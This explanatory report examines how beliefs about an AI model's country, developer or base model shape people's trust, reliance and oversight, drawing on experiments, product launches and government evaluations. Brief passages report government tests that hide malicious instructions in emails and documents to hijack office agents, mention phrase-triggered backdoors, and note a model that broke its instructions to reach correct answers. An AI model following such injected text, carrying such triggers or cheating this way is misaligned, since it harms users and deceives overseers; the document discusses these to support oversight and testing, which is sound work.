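# How Beliefs About an AI Model's Origins Affect Reliance and Oversight

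## What people can believe about where a model comes from

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies use these models to draft letters, write software and summarise records, and often a person has to read the output before it takes effect. That person usually has some idea of where the model came from. For example, they may think that an American or a Chinese company made it, or that it learned from medical journals or from whatever was on the internet. An *origin belief* is what a person thinks, correctly or not, about a model's country, developer, base model or training data. The *base model* is the trained model on which a company builds its product, and another company may have made it.

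Researchers have begun to study whether beliefs about a model's origin change how far people follow it, how closely they check it and when they overrule it. For example, an insurance company employee who must approve letters that a model drafts to customers might hear from a colleague that the model is foreign. That description is imprecise, because many people helped make the model, and they may have worked in different countries for different companies.

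### How a model comes to exist

Building a model starts with a very large amount of text. SK Telecom, a South Korean company, trained its model A.X K2 on about 8.2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The text included web pages, computer code, books and synthetic data, which is text written by other models. The English web text and code came mainly from collections published by NVIDIA, the American chip maker. For another model trained with Korean in mind, about 70% of the whole corpus came from NVIDIA, according to the technical report *Motif 3* (2026).

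In pretraining, a computer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts a collection of text well. A pretrained model can continue a text but follows instructions badly, so developers hire people to write good answers, label examples and rate competing answers. The developers then train the model further on the results. These workers don't have to live where the developer is based, and their sense of what is helpful or rude affects how the finished model replies.

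The developer is also subject to the laws of a country, whose courts and regulators can compel it to hand over data or suppress an answer, for example. The model itself may run elsewhere. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run a copy. The insurer could run a Chinese company's model on its own servers without customers' details leaving the building.

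Finally, a company may take somebody else's model as a base, train it for a special purpose and sell it under a new name. So "foreign" could refer to the text, the raters, the developer, the legal home, the servers or the base model, and the employee's colleague may not know which.

### Right about one part, wrong about another

People hold separate beliefs about a model's origins, even when they use a country's name as shorthand for all of them. For *Which AI do you trust?*, published in Melbourne Asia Review, Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular users of AI in Shanghai in early 2025. One office worker preferred a Chinese model because she wanted her data to stay in China, where she would know how to complain if something went wrong. Her belief was about where a model's company is legally based and where it stores data. A lawyer thought that Chinese models gave evasive answers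 about the government's failings, which is a belief about what developers had trained the models to do. A graduate student used the Chinese model DeepSeek for most things because she suspected that ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government. But she used ChatGPT when she wanted to complain about her university, because she thought the Chinese government would not find out.

Twenty people in one city cannot show how common such reasoning is. But the student's two habits make sense only if "where is it from?" has several answers, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. Her belief that data given to DeepSeek stays in China may be correct for the company's own app but would be wrong for a copy of the same model on an American firm's servers.

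Experimenters work with *origin labels*, statements shown to a person about where a model comes from, which may be true or made up for the experiment. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate with a chatbot. They introduced it as "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, in half of the conditions and as "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese company, in the other half. The chatbot was always GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, so both labels named the wrong developer, although the American label gave the right country. The introduction gave no details of training data or servers, so participants who cared about those had to guess from the company's nationality.

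A belief about a model's origin also differs from the belief that a machine rather than a person wrote a text. Many experiments study the second belief by showing people an article or a piece of advice and varying whether the accompanying note credits a human or an AI. Any effect may come from what readers think of machines in general, for instance that nobody put effort into the text or that nobody will take responsibility for it. Studies of origin always present a machine as the source and vary which machine it is. All participants in the experiment by Liu and colleagues knew they were dealing with a chatbot. The insurance employee also knows that a machine is involved, since her job exists because a model drafts the letters. She would learn nothing new from an "AI-generated" label, so findings about such labels are a poor guide to how she will respond when she learns that the model is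 foreign.

### Products that did not name their base model

Beliefs about a model's origins matter partly because people often cannot tell from a product where its model came from. Several launches in 2025 and 2026 show why this is difficult.

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, released a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that an outside developer discovered this within hours by routing the editor's traffic through a local proxy and reading the model's identifier in an outgoing request, but The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees with the discovery. Cursor's co-founder, Aman Sanger, called the omission "a miss". In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot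 congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor compared possible base models on measures such as coding knowledge and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor continued the model's pretraining on data that was mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing work behind the final product, as reported in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). By that measure Composer 2 is mostly Cursor's work, although its starting weights came from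 Moonshot. A customer could therefore be right that an American company sold the model but wrong to infer that the same company had trained it from the beginning.

The launch could also mislead people about the training data. According to The Decoder, Sanger had told Bloomberg that the model was trained exclusively on code. That could be true only of Cursor's own training, because Kimi K2.5 is a general-purpose model that had already been trained on much besides code.

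South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, which was running a contest for independent Korean models, had to decide how much borrowing a "national" model could contain. Naver, whose cloud division was one of the five contestants, presented its models on 29 December 2025 under a headline that included the words "Built from the Ground Up". Naver did not mention in the announcement that it had taken its encoders, the components that turn images or sound into numbers the rest of the model can process, from another company. They came from the Qwen family of the Chinese company Alibaba, as SemiAnalysis reported, and were separate networks attached to Naver's own.

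On 15 January 2026 the ministry disqualified Naver's team. *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the ministry required an independent model to start from fresh weights and be trained by its own makers, and that licences were not the problem. Digital Today reported that the ministry's guidance had already ruled out fine-tuned versions of foreign models. Naver's case was less clear-cut because its model was largely domestic but contained a foreign part. The model failed the ministry's test of independence, but an ordinary user would still have had some grounds for calling it Korean.

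The evidence about the base of Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model, is weaker than for Composer 2, whose base both companies confirmed. Rakuten (2026) introduced the model as Japan's largest high-performance model, trained with partial funding from a government programme. The company credited "the best from the open source community" without naming a base model. Within hours, developers found DeepSeek's name in the model's configuration file, according to *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Such an entry identifies a design, but a company could in principle train that design from scratch.

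Some firms correct the record quickly. Huxiu also describes how HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed company, launched a model on 2 September 2026 as "100% Saudi". Readers noticed that its size matched that of a recent model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, and the man who had posted the announcement confirmed the connection. The press release that HUMAIN (2026) issued the next day names MiniMax as the developer in its headline. (The same Huxiu article lists Cursor under Europe, so even people writing about the origins of models get them wrong.)

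The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, concluded that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track, because anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products. The report is a political document that argues for American alternatives, but the launches support this conclusion. The committees also accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to harvest the output of American models and copy their abilities. If that is right, some "Chinese" models were trained partly on text generated by American ones.

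Outsiders exposed the cases at Cursor and Rakuten, and nobody knows how many similar products have gone unnoticed. Cursor had more than a million customers a day, according to Bloomberg, but the reports don't include any survey of what those customers had believed about the model. Anyone who relied on the launch announcement had no reason to connect the model to Moonshot.

### Trust, reliance and oversight

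Suppose the insurance employee's colleague is right and the model is foreign in some sense that matters. Whether this changes anything depends on what she does next, and people use the word "trust" for several different things she might do.

Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, uses a definition of trust from the management scholars Mayer and colleagues (1995). They define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to you, whether or not you can monitor or control that party. They traced the impression that someone is trustworthy to three qualities. *Ability* is competence at the task. *Benevolence* is caring about the other person and meaning well. *Integrity* is holding to acceptable principles, being fair and keeping one's word.

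Mayer and colleagues had people and organisations in mind. For AI, Liu and colleagues use a coarser division from Choung and colleagues (2023). *Functionality trust* is the belief that a system is competent and works, which corresponds to ability. *Human-like trust* is the belief that a system, or those behind it, is honest and means well, which covers benevolence and integrity. The match is imperfect, because dependability in a colleague is a matter of character and counts as integrity, whereas most people would see consistent results from a program as a sign that it works. Still, people seem to keep the two beliefs separate. An employee can think a foreign model writes excellent letters and still wonder whose interests it serves. In the experiment, the Chinese label lowered human-like trust before the conversation began but did not change functionality trust.

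*Reliance* means acting on a model's output, which is different from saying that one trusts it. Inie cites two questions that Hoffman and colleagues distilled from earlier questionnaires, which ask whether people trust the machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. The second question comes closer to measuring reliance, but the answers are still self-reports, and people misjudge what they would do. Inie's survey of more than 450 people used descriptions of fictional products, so it could collect reasons for trust but could not observe reliance. *Appropriate reliance* means following the model when it is right and not when it is wrong.

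*Oversight* is checking a model's output with the authority to accept, change or reject it. An *override* is a decision to change or reject it. A customer who takes a chatbot's advice relies on the chatbot without overseeing it. The insurance employee does both. When she approves a letter, she relies on the model, and her company relies on her to have checked it.

When she learns that the model is foreign, she may first of all feel differently about it. In a staff survey, she would now rate the model as less honest. But she still reads the letters as she did before and approves the same ones, so customers couldn't tell that anything had changed.

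She may instead check differently, comparing every sum in a letter with the file where she used to skim. This takes time and helps only if the letters contain errors that a closer reading can find. She may also look for the wrong problem. An employee worried about foreign propaganda could search the letters for political slant and miss a wrong deadline.

Or she may start rejecting more letters without checking them any more than before. She now sends a letter back for a clumsy sentence that she would have let through last week. She will stop some bad letters this way, but also some good ones, and you can't tell from the number of rejections alone how many were of each kind.

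Each of these responses can occur without the others. She could feel uneasy and do nothing, or she could check harder, find the letters sound and approve more of them than before. Most of the evidence on which responses an origin belief produces comes from members of the public, such as the American adults who debated with "ZhengheAI". They had no file to check the chatbot's claims against and were not responsible to anyone for catching its mistakes.

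## Measuring reliance and oversight separately from stated trust

A staff survey can show that the insurance employee thinks less well of a foreign model, but not whether she now reads the letters more closely or sends more of them back. To find that out, a researcher has to observe how she handles letters with known faults. That takes much more work than a questionnaire, so many studies use only trust scores, even though people's behaviour can contradict their answers about trust.

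### When people use what they distrust

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students trusted teaching assistants, who had taught the material before, but rarely asked them for help for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI a great deal, even though they thought it invented things and reasoned badly. One student who called it "terrible at math" also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depended on how competent the students thought a source was, while reliance depended on how easy and how embarrassing it was to ask.

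Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is. No one observed the students studying, so their reliance is also self-reported. But the explanation is plausible, and a version of it would apply to the insurer. The company chose the model, and an employee with forty letters to approve by the end of the day can't switch to another, whatever she thinks of it.

A trust score also doesn't measure whether reliance is appropriate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results without having judged anything. They reviewed 22 studies that compared what people accepted and rejected with the correct answers. Twenty used novices, so they provide little evidence about professional overseers. People may also check a model's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.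 *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work that found this effect.

### How far advice moves a person

Many experiments on reliance borrow a procedure from research on human advice, the judge-advisor framework. A person answers a question, sees some advice and answers again. If the answers are numbers, the researcher can calculate the *weight of advice*, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

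weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the employee thinks a repair will cost €1,000. The model's estimate is €1,400, and she settles on €1,100. She has moved €100 of a possible €400, so her weight of advice is 0.25. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. A negative value means she moved away from it.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, used this measure with students at the University of Osaka. The students estimated how much of a news article a human had written, then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from another student. They earned more money for more accurate answers. The payment matters because, as Fu and Hanaki note, attitude surveys don't directly measure how people use advice when they have an incentive to be right. Students gave ChatGPT's estimates an average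 weight of 0.592, compared with 0.326 for those of fellow students.

The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Fu and Hanaki dropped 116 of 2,610 answers for this reason. When the two numbers are close, a small revision can produce a very large ratio, so researchers often discard answers with small gaps or cut off extreme values.

Such choices can change the result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made forecasts with advice from an "enterprise AI" or a "personal AI". Pooling all the rounds gave the enterprise AI more weight (0.65 against 0.55), but averaging each participant's ratios put the personal AI slightly ahead (0.41 against 0.38). Pooling gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. For example, a participant who moves 600 units across a gap of 1,000,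 then 10 units across a gap of 100, has an average weight of 0.35 but a pooled weight of about 0.60. The confidence intervals for the pooled figures overlap widely, so neither ranking is secure. An experiment on origin labels could have the same problem, which is a good reason to choose the calculation before collecting the data.

Weight of advice measures reliance but not whether the reliance was wise. An employee who adopts a wrong estimate in full scores 1, just as she would for a right one. The measure also requires an initial answer, as does the usual alternative for yes-or-no questions, the "switch fraction", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their initial answer to match the AI's. Neither measure fits the insurance employee, because she only approves or rejects the model's letter and doesn't draft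 her own first.

### Discrimination and the override threshold

Two overseers can reject the same number of letters, one because they are good at spotting errors and the other because they are hard to please. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to distinguish these cases. Psychologists use the theory to study, for example, whether a person noticed a faint light.

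The theory assumes that every output leaves the overseer with some doubt. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but some errors look fine and some correct letters look odd, so the levels of doubt overlap. The overseer rejects an output when the doubt exceeds the *override threshold*. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and it depends on how far apart their levels of doubt are. An overseer can change the threshold at will, for instance because the stakes have risen, without getting better at spotting errors.

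To calculate both, the researcher needs two proportions. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects. The function z turns each proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

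D-prime measures discrimination. It is 0 for someone who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often, and it rises as the overseer tells them apart better. The criterion measures the override threshold. With hits defined as they are here, a high positive value means that the overseer needs a lot of doubt before rejecting anything. (A rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make z infinite, so researchers adjust such rates slightly.)

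In a hypothetical case, two overseers each check the same 100 letters, 20 of which are wrong. Overseer A has heard that the model comes from a trusted source, and overseer B has heard that it comes from a distrusted one.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters rejected, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Right letters rejected, out of 80 | 4 | 20 |
| Hit rate | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| False alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.25 |
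| D-prime | 1.39 | 1.20 |
| Criterion c | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 74 |
| Cost if a missed error counts as 5 and a false rejection as 1 | 64 | 50 |

Counting correct decisions means assuming that rejecting a wrong letter corrects it and rejecting a right letter makes it wrong. A makes more correct decisions and has the higher d-prime, but 20 wrong letters are too few to conclude much from the difference in d-prime. If B had caught one more, B's d-prime would have been 1.35. The clear difference is in the threshold, as B needs much less doubt to reject a letter.

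Whether B's suspicion is a fault depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rejecting a good letter may only mean that a colleague reads it again, while sending a letter with the wrong deadline could cause a customer to lose her claim. If a missed error is five times as harmful as a false rejection, A's 12 missed errors and 4 false rejections do as much harm as 64 false rejections, and B's 6 and 20 do as much as 50. B's mistakes do less harm in total whenever a missed error is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a false rejection. So suspicion about a model's origin can improve oversight even if it doesn't make the overseer better at spotting errors.

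*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), by researchers who are developing a commercial test of how well people use AI, treats over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. By that standard, A is over-reliant, and B's threshold is close to the best available to someone with B's discrimination. A could do better still by keeping the same discrimination and becoming strict enough to catch 16 of the wrong letters. A would then also reject about 23 right ones, and the cost would be about 43. A's manager could ask for this by explaining what a missed error costs, without mentioning where the model came from.

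Suspicion of an AI does harm when people already reject too much of its advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgement, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d-prime of only about 0.4, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and mostly kept their original answers. (Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit, so a positive criterion means reluctance to accept advice.) The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so a label that made these people more suspicious would probably have made their decisions worse, and a reassuring one might have improved them.

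### The same output under different labels

The cleanest way to test the effect of an origin belief is to give everyone the same outputs and change only the label. A researcher could plant errors in a set of letters and randomly tell overseers that either an American or a Chinese company made the model. Since both groups see the same letters, any difference too large to be chance must come from the label. Comparing the groups' hit rates and false alarm rates shows whether the label changed discrimination, the threshold or both. It would help to have a third group do a *blind review*, checking the letters without knowing which model or developer produced them. Without that comparison, the researcher can't tell whether one label made people lenient or the other made them strict.

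Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou used this design in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) to compare advice labelled as AI with advice labelled as human. The labels did not concern a model's origin, but the experiment shows how much detail the design can reveal. In four tasks, including dating paintings and spotting sarcasm, participants gave an answer, saw advice and could then change their answer. Under both labels, the advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which the researchers sometimes shifted at random to make it less accurate. Both groups read that their source was 80% accurate.

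When dating paintings, people changed their answers in 52% of cases after advice labeled "AI" and 46% after advice labeled "human". With sarcasm the order reversed, at 34% for AI and 40% for human. In all four tasks, people changed their answers more often when the advice was attributed to the source most participants expected to do better, even though everyone had read the same accuracy figure. But once people decided to use the advice, they moved about equally far under either label. An average weight of advice would have obscured this pattern, because an average of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved a little or that three people in ten adopted the advice completely.

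Using the same model under every label does not fully control what participants read. Liu and colleagues used one model behind their American and Chinese labels, but a chatbot's replies depend on what each person types, so no two participants read the same words. Fixed outputs give the researcher more control but make the task less natural.

Comparing real products makes it much harder to isolate the effect of a model's origin. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both domestic and international AI products. On a five-point scale, respondents gave DeepSeek 3.44 and ChatGPT 3.18 for affective trust, which covers emotional attachment and the sense that a product means well. For cognitive trust, which covers competence and reliability, the scores were 3.58 and 3.50. DeepSeek is the Chinese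 product, but it may also handle Chinese idiom better, and the two products have different capabilities. People in mainland China also often reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, so dropped connections could have lowered its scores regardless of what respondents thought of its American origin.

In the survey, DeepSeek's lead in affective trust was 0.09 points among people with low trust in the Chinese government's handling of AI and 0.43 among those with high trust. This difference is harder to attribute to the products themselves, and it suggests that origin played some part. But people who trust the government may also use DeepSeek more, or for different things, and the survey measured only stated trust.

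Fu and Hanaki's comparison of ChatGPT with fellow students has a similar weakness, although it measured behaviour. The two sources' advice was almost equally accurate on average but not identical, so the students may have responded partly to the numbers they were given. The weight of advice for ChatGPT also fell from 0.592 in the 2023 and 2024 sessions to 0.505 when Fu and Hanaki repeated the condition in 2025. Advice from linguists, which they also tested in 2025, had a weight of 0.551, higher than ChatGPT's 2025 figure but lower than its earlier one.

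The drawback of made-up labels is that an invented company has no reputation. People may have formed their view of DeepSeek or OpenAI over years of news and daily use, and one paragraph about an unfamiliar firm can't reproduce that. An experiment could instead put real developers' names on identical outputs, but participants who know a product well might notice that the style was wrong.

### Forgotten labels and effects that fail to appear

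A label can affect people only if they register what it says, so researchers often ask participants to recall it at the end of the study (a recall check). Liu and colleagues asked for the chatbot's name and country after the conversation and excluded the 40 of 443 participants who got either one wrong.

An analysis that excludes people who forget the origin label measures the label's effect only on those who remember it. Suppose the label makes people reject 10% more of the outputs if they remember it and has no effect on the 30% who forget it. The analysis would report an effect of 10%, but a company that puts the label on its software would see an effect of 7% across all its employees. The people who forget are also likely to be those who never cared where the model came from.

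Excluding participants who can't recall the label can also undo the random assignment. If American participants find a Chinese name harder to remember than an English one, more people will be excluded from the Chinese group, and those who remain may be more attentive or more interested in politics. A difference between the groups could then come from who remained rather than from the label. The safest course is to report results both with and without those who failed the check. Asking about the label before the task would avoid some forgetting, but it would also draw attention to the label in a way that workplaces don't.

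In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the label had no detectable effect on how far the chatbot changed people's minds. Excluding people who forget a label usually makes its effect look larger, so the exclusions are unlikely to explain this result. Still, failing to detect an effect is only weak evidence of no effect, since a small or noisy study can miss even large ones.

An *equivalence test* deals with this by checking whether the data rule out any effect big enough to matter. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then tests separately in each direction whether the true effect is smaller than that. If both tests succeed, the effect is probably too small to matter. Liu and colleagues set the limit at 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest effect their study had a good chance of detecting. The test succeeded, with a p-value of 0.037, below the 0.05 threshold.

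That limit was generous. The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations, which would also count as too small to matter under a limit of 0.28. With the limit at 0.26, the test for persuasion would have narrowly failed. So the results don't rule out that the label reduced persuasion by nearly as much as it reduced trust, although the researchers observed a much smaller difference, about 0.1.

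Liu and colleagues also report a *Bayes factor*, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Theirs was 12, so the data were about twelve times as probable if the label made no difference to persuasion as if it made one. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of no difference at about 92%. But the Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis predicts. The researchers used a common approximation that allows for fairly large effects, which favours "no difference" when the real effect is small.

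For oversight, a limit based on the decisions themselves would be more useful. Berger and colleagues did something similar when they treated any difference in accuracy of less than one percentage point as negligible. An insurer might accept a label that changes the share of errors its employees catch by up to five percentage points. If employees catch around half of the errors, an experiment would need roughly 1,700 judgements of wrong letters under each label to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than that. With 20 wrong letters per person, each group would need more than 80 employees, and probably a larger number because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

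## When a model's origin is a good reason to trust or doubt it

When an experimenter puts different origin labels on the same output, the labels give no information about its quality. Outside experiments, models with different origins do differ, so the insurance employee may have good reason to read a letter more carefully because of where the model came from. Whether she does depends on how well the origin predicts the faults she has to catch and on what else she knows about the model.

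### The argument that origin is evidence

The argument for taking origin into account has three premises:

1. Developers differ in their training data, their incentives and their legal duties.
2. These differences affect how their models behave.
3. Users can't inspect that behaviour directly.

If all three hold, a model's origin is evidence about something users can't see, just as the make of a used car is evidence about an engine the buyer can't take apart.

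Developers' legal duties clearly differ between countries. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values", and a developer that serves only Americans has no such duty. Training data differs less than one might expect from the developers' nationalities. The Korean-language model, for example, was trained mostly on NVIDIA's text. As for incentives, the House Committee on Homeland Security regards the free release of Chinese models' weights as a deliberate, state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent on them. If so, the developers have a reason to make their models work well, at least until customers find it hard to leave. That incentive would support functionality trust but undermine human-like trust.

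Whether such differences show up in a model's behaviour depends on the task. CPD Blog's *AI's Country-of-Origin Effect* compares the answers ChatGPT, the French model Mistral and DeepSeek gave when asked why America supports Ukraine. The three gave many of the same reasons with different emphasis. ChatGPT presented a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan as a threat to global stability, DeepSeek presented it as a challenge to American dominance, and Mistral said more about Europe. But DeepSeek also brought up Russian war crimes and "Russian Energy Blackmail", which a mouthpiece for a government friendly to Moscow would be unlikely to do. One question isn't enough to separate the effect of a country from the ordinary variation in a chatbot's answers, and the insurance employee would learn little about letters on burst pipes from a slant on Ukraine.

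The premise about inspection is only partly true. The employee can compare a letter with the customer's file, and independent testers publish results for many well-known models. The argument is therefore strongest when the model is new to the user and nobody else has tested it, and it should weaken as the user gains experience.

### How a track record displaces origin

A *prior* is what a person believes before seeing the evidence in question. For a belief about a proportion, such as the share of a model's outputs that are right, statisticians often use a *Beta distribution*, which has two parameters, a and b. They work like counts of right and wrong outputs that the person has already seen, even if the belief comes from reputation alone. The expected accuracy is a / (a + b). Once the person has checked n outputs and found k of them right, it becomes:

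expected accuracy = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

Suppose one user trusts a model's origin and starts with a Beta(18, 2) prior for the model's accuracy, while another distrusts its origin and starts with Beta(10, 10). They then check the same outputs, 90% of which are right.

| | Trusting user | Distrusting user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any use | 18/20 = 90% | 10/20 = 50% | 40 points |
| After 50 checked outputs, 45 right | 63/70 = 90% | 55/70 = 79% | 11 points |
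| After 500 checked outputs, 450 right | 468/520 = 90% | 460/520 = 88.5% | 1.5 points |

Each user began with a prior weighted as heavily as 20 outputs, so the gap after n outputs is 40 × 20 / (20 + n) percentage points. After a few weeks of checked letters, their initial opinions of the country would hardly matter.

A stronger prior takes more evidence to change. Someone who starts with Beta(100, 100) also expects 50% accuracy, but after the same 500 outputs would estimate only 79%. How strong the prior should be depends on how much models of the same origin resemble each other. Beta(10, 10) suits someone who thinks that nearly all models of that origin are between about 29% and 71% accurate. Beta(100, 100) narrows that range to about 43% to 57%, which is a strong claim about models that may have little in common besides their country of origin.

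The calculation assumes that users find out which outputs were right. In practice, the insurance employee learns of an error only if she catches it or a customer complains. Suppose that 50 of 500 letters are wrong and that, like overseer A in the earlier example, she catches 40% of the errors. If she counts every other letter as correct, she will think the model is 96% accurate when it is 90% accurate. Reviewing more letters the same way won't correct her estimate, but her company could correct it by having someone thoroughly check a random sample of all the letters.

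The calculation also assumes that the model stays the same. If a supplier replaces the base model without telling its customers, the employee's 500 letters are evidence about a model she no longer uses. They are still some evidence about the supplier, but she should give them less weight.

### Faults that ordinary use seldom reveals

Some faults are so rare that even a long record provides little evidence of whether a model has them. Suppose one user sees a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault that appears once in 10,000 outputs, and another user sees a 1% chance. A model with this fault would still produce 500 outputs without showing it about 95% of the time. After 500 outputs with no sign of the fault, the first user should lower the estimate only to 9.6% and the second to 0.95%. The first estimate is still about ten times the second, so if the users initially differed because of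 their beliefs about the model's origin, those beliefs still affect their estimates almost as much as they did at the start.

Other faults may be common but limited to certain topics. A model that distorts every answer about Taiwan could write perfect insurance letters for years. A developer could also train a model to misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, and users who never type the phrase would see nothing wrong. Checking more ordinary insurance letters wouldn't reveal either fault. Testers would have to try the topics or situations where a fault is likely, and knowing where the model comes from can help them choose.

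The insurer also cannot tell from the quality of a letter whether a copy of the customer's file is stored on a server abroad. To find out, it would check its contract, its network traffic and the location of the servers. The developer's nationality matters here mainly if the insurer sends files to the developer's own service.

So people can reasonably keep giving origin the same weight when judging whether a model has these faults, though this doesn't settle how much weight it deserved in the first place. The House committees concluded that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is a good reason to test more thoroughly, but the fact that a test can't rule out a fault is not evidence that the fault exists. Tests of American models have the same limitation.

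### What government tests have found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested a series of Chinese models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released the previous month. CAISI judged the model's overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

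The size of the gap depended on the test. On graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. One possible reason is that a developer can train on material resembling a public test, deliberately or by accident, but not on a test that outsiders have never seen. A company choosing a model for programming would learn more from the private test than from the science score or the model's Chinese origin.

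The security results were mixed. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to test whether they could hijack a model working in a simulated office. None of the publicly known attacks it tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. An automated system also developed attacks specifically for each model. GLM-5.2 held out against these longer than the other open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but not as long as the closed American ones. These results matter to an insurer whose model reads customers' emails, because a fraudster could hide an instruction in one.

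GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building attacks on software. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but used the American models, which were closed, through online services with the developers' extra safeguards switched on. The difference in refusals could therefore come from those safeguards or from the choice to publish weights, rather than from anything about China. CAISI notes that tests through Z.ai's own service might have given different results.

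Two weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a model by Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A low hacking score is a poor reason to distrust a model for writing letters, but people who hear only that a government test placed a Chinese model "well behind" may take it as a judgment of the model's general quality.

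Other testers have found smaller gaps. In October 2026 the independent evaluation company Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world for general ability, three points behind the best American model (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). A DeepSeek model came second in the company's cybersecurity ranking. These results don't contradict CAISI's, since the models, tests and months all differ, but they show how soon a belief about a country's models can become outdated. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable at writing attack code (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). The security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 sometimes broke its instructions to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its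 way to correct answers*).

A developer's own figures aren't a neutral alternative. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, it put the model about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's technical report had presented the model more favorably, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also has a stake in the results. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST quoted the Secretary of Commerce, who called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may still be sound, and the GLM-5.2 assessment includes several results that favour the Chinese model. But a reader who discounts DeepSeek's figures because DeepSeek produced them should apply some of the same caution to figures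 from a government that promotes American AI.

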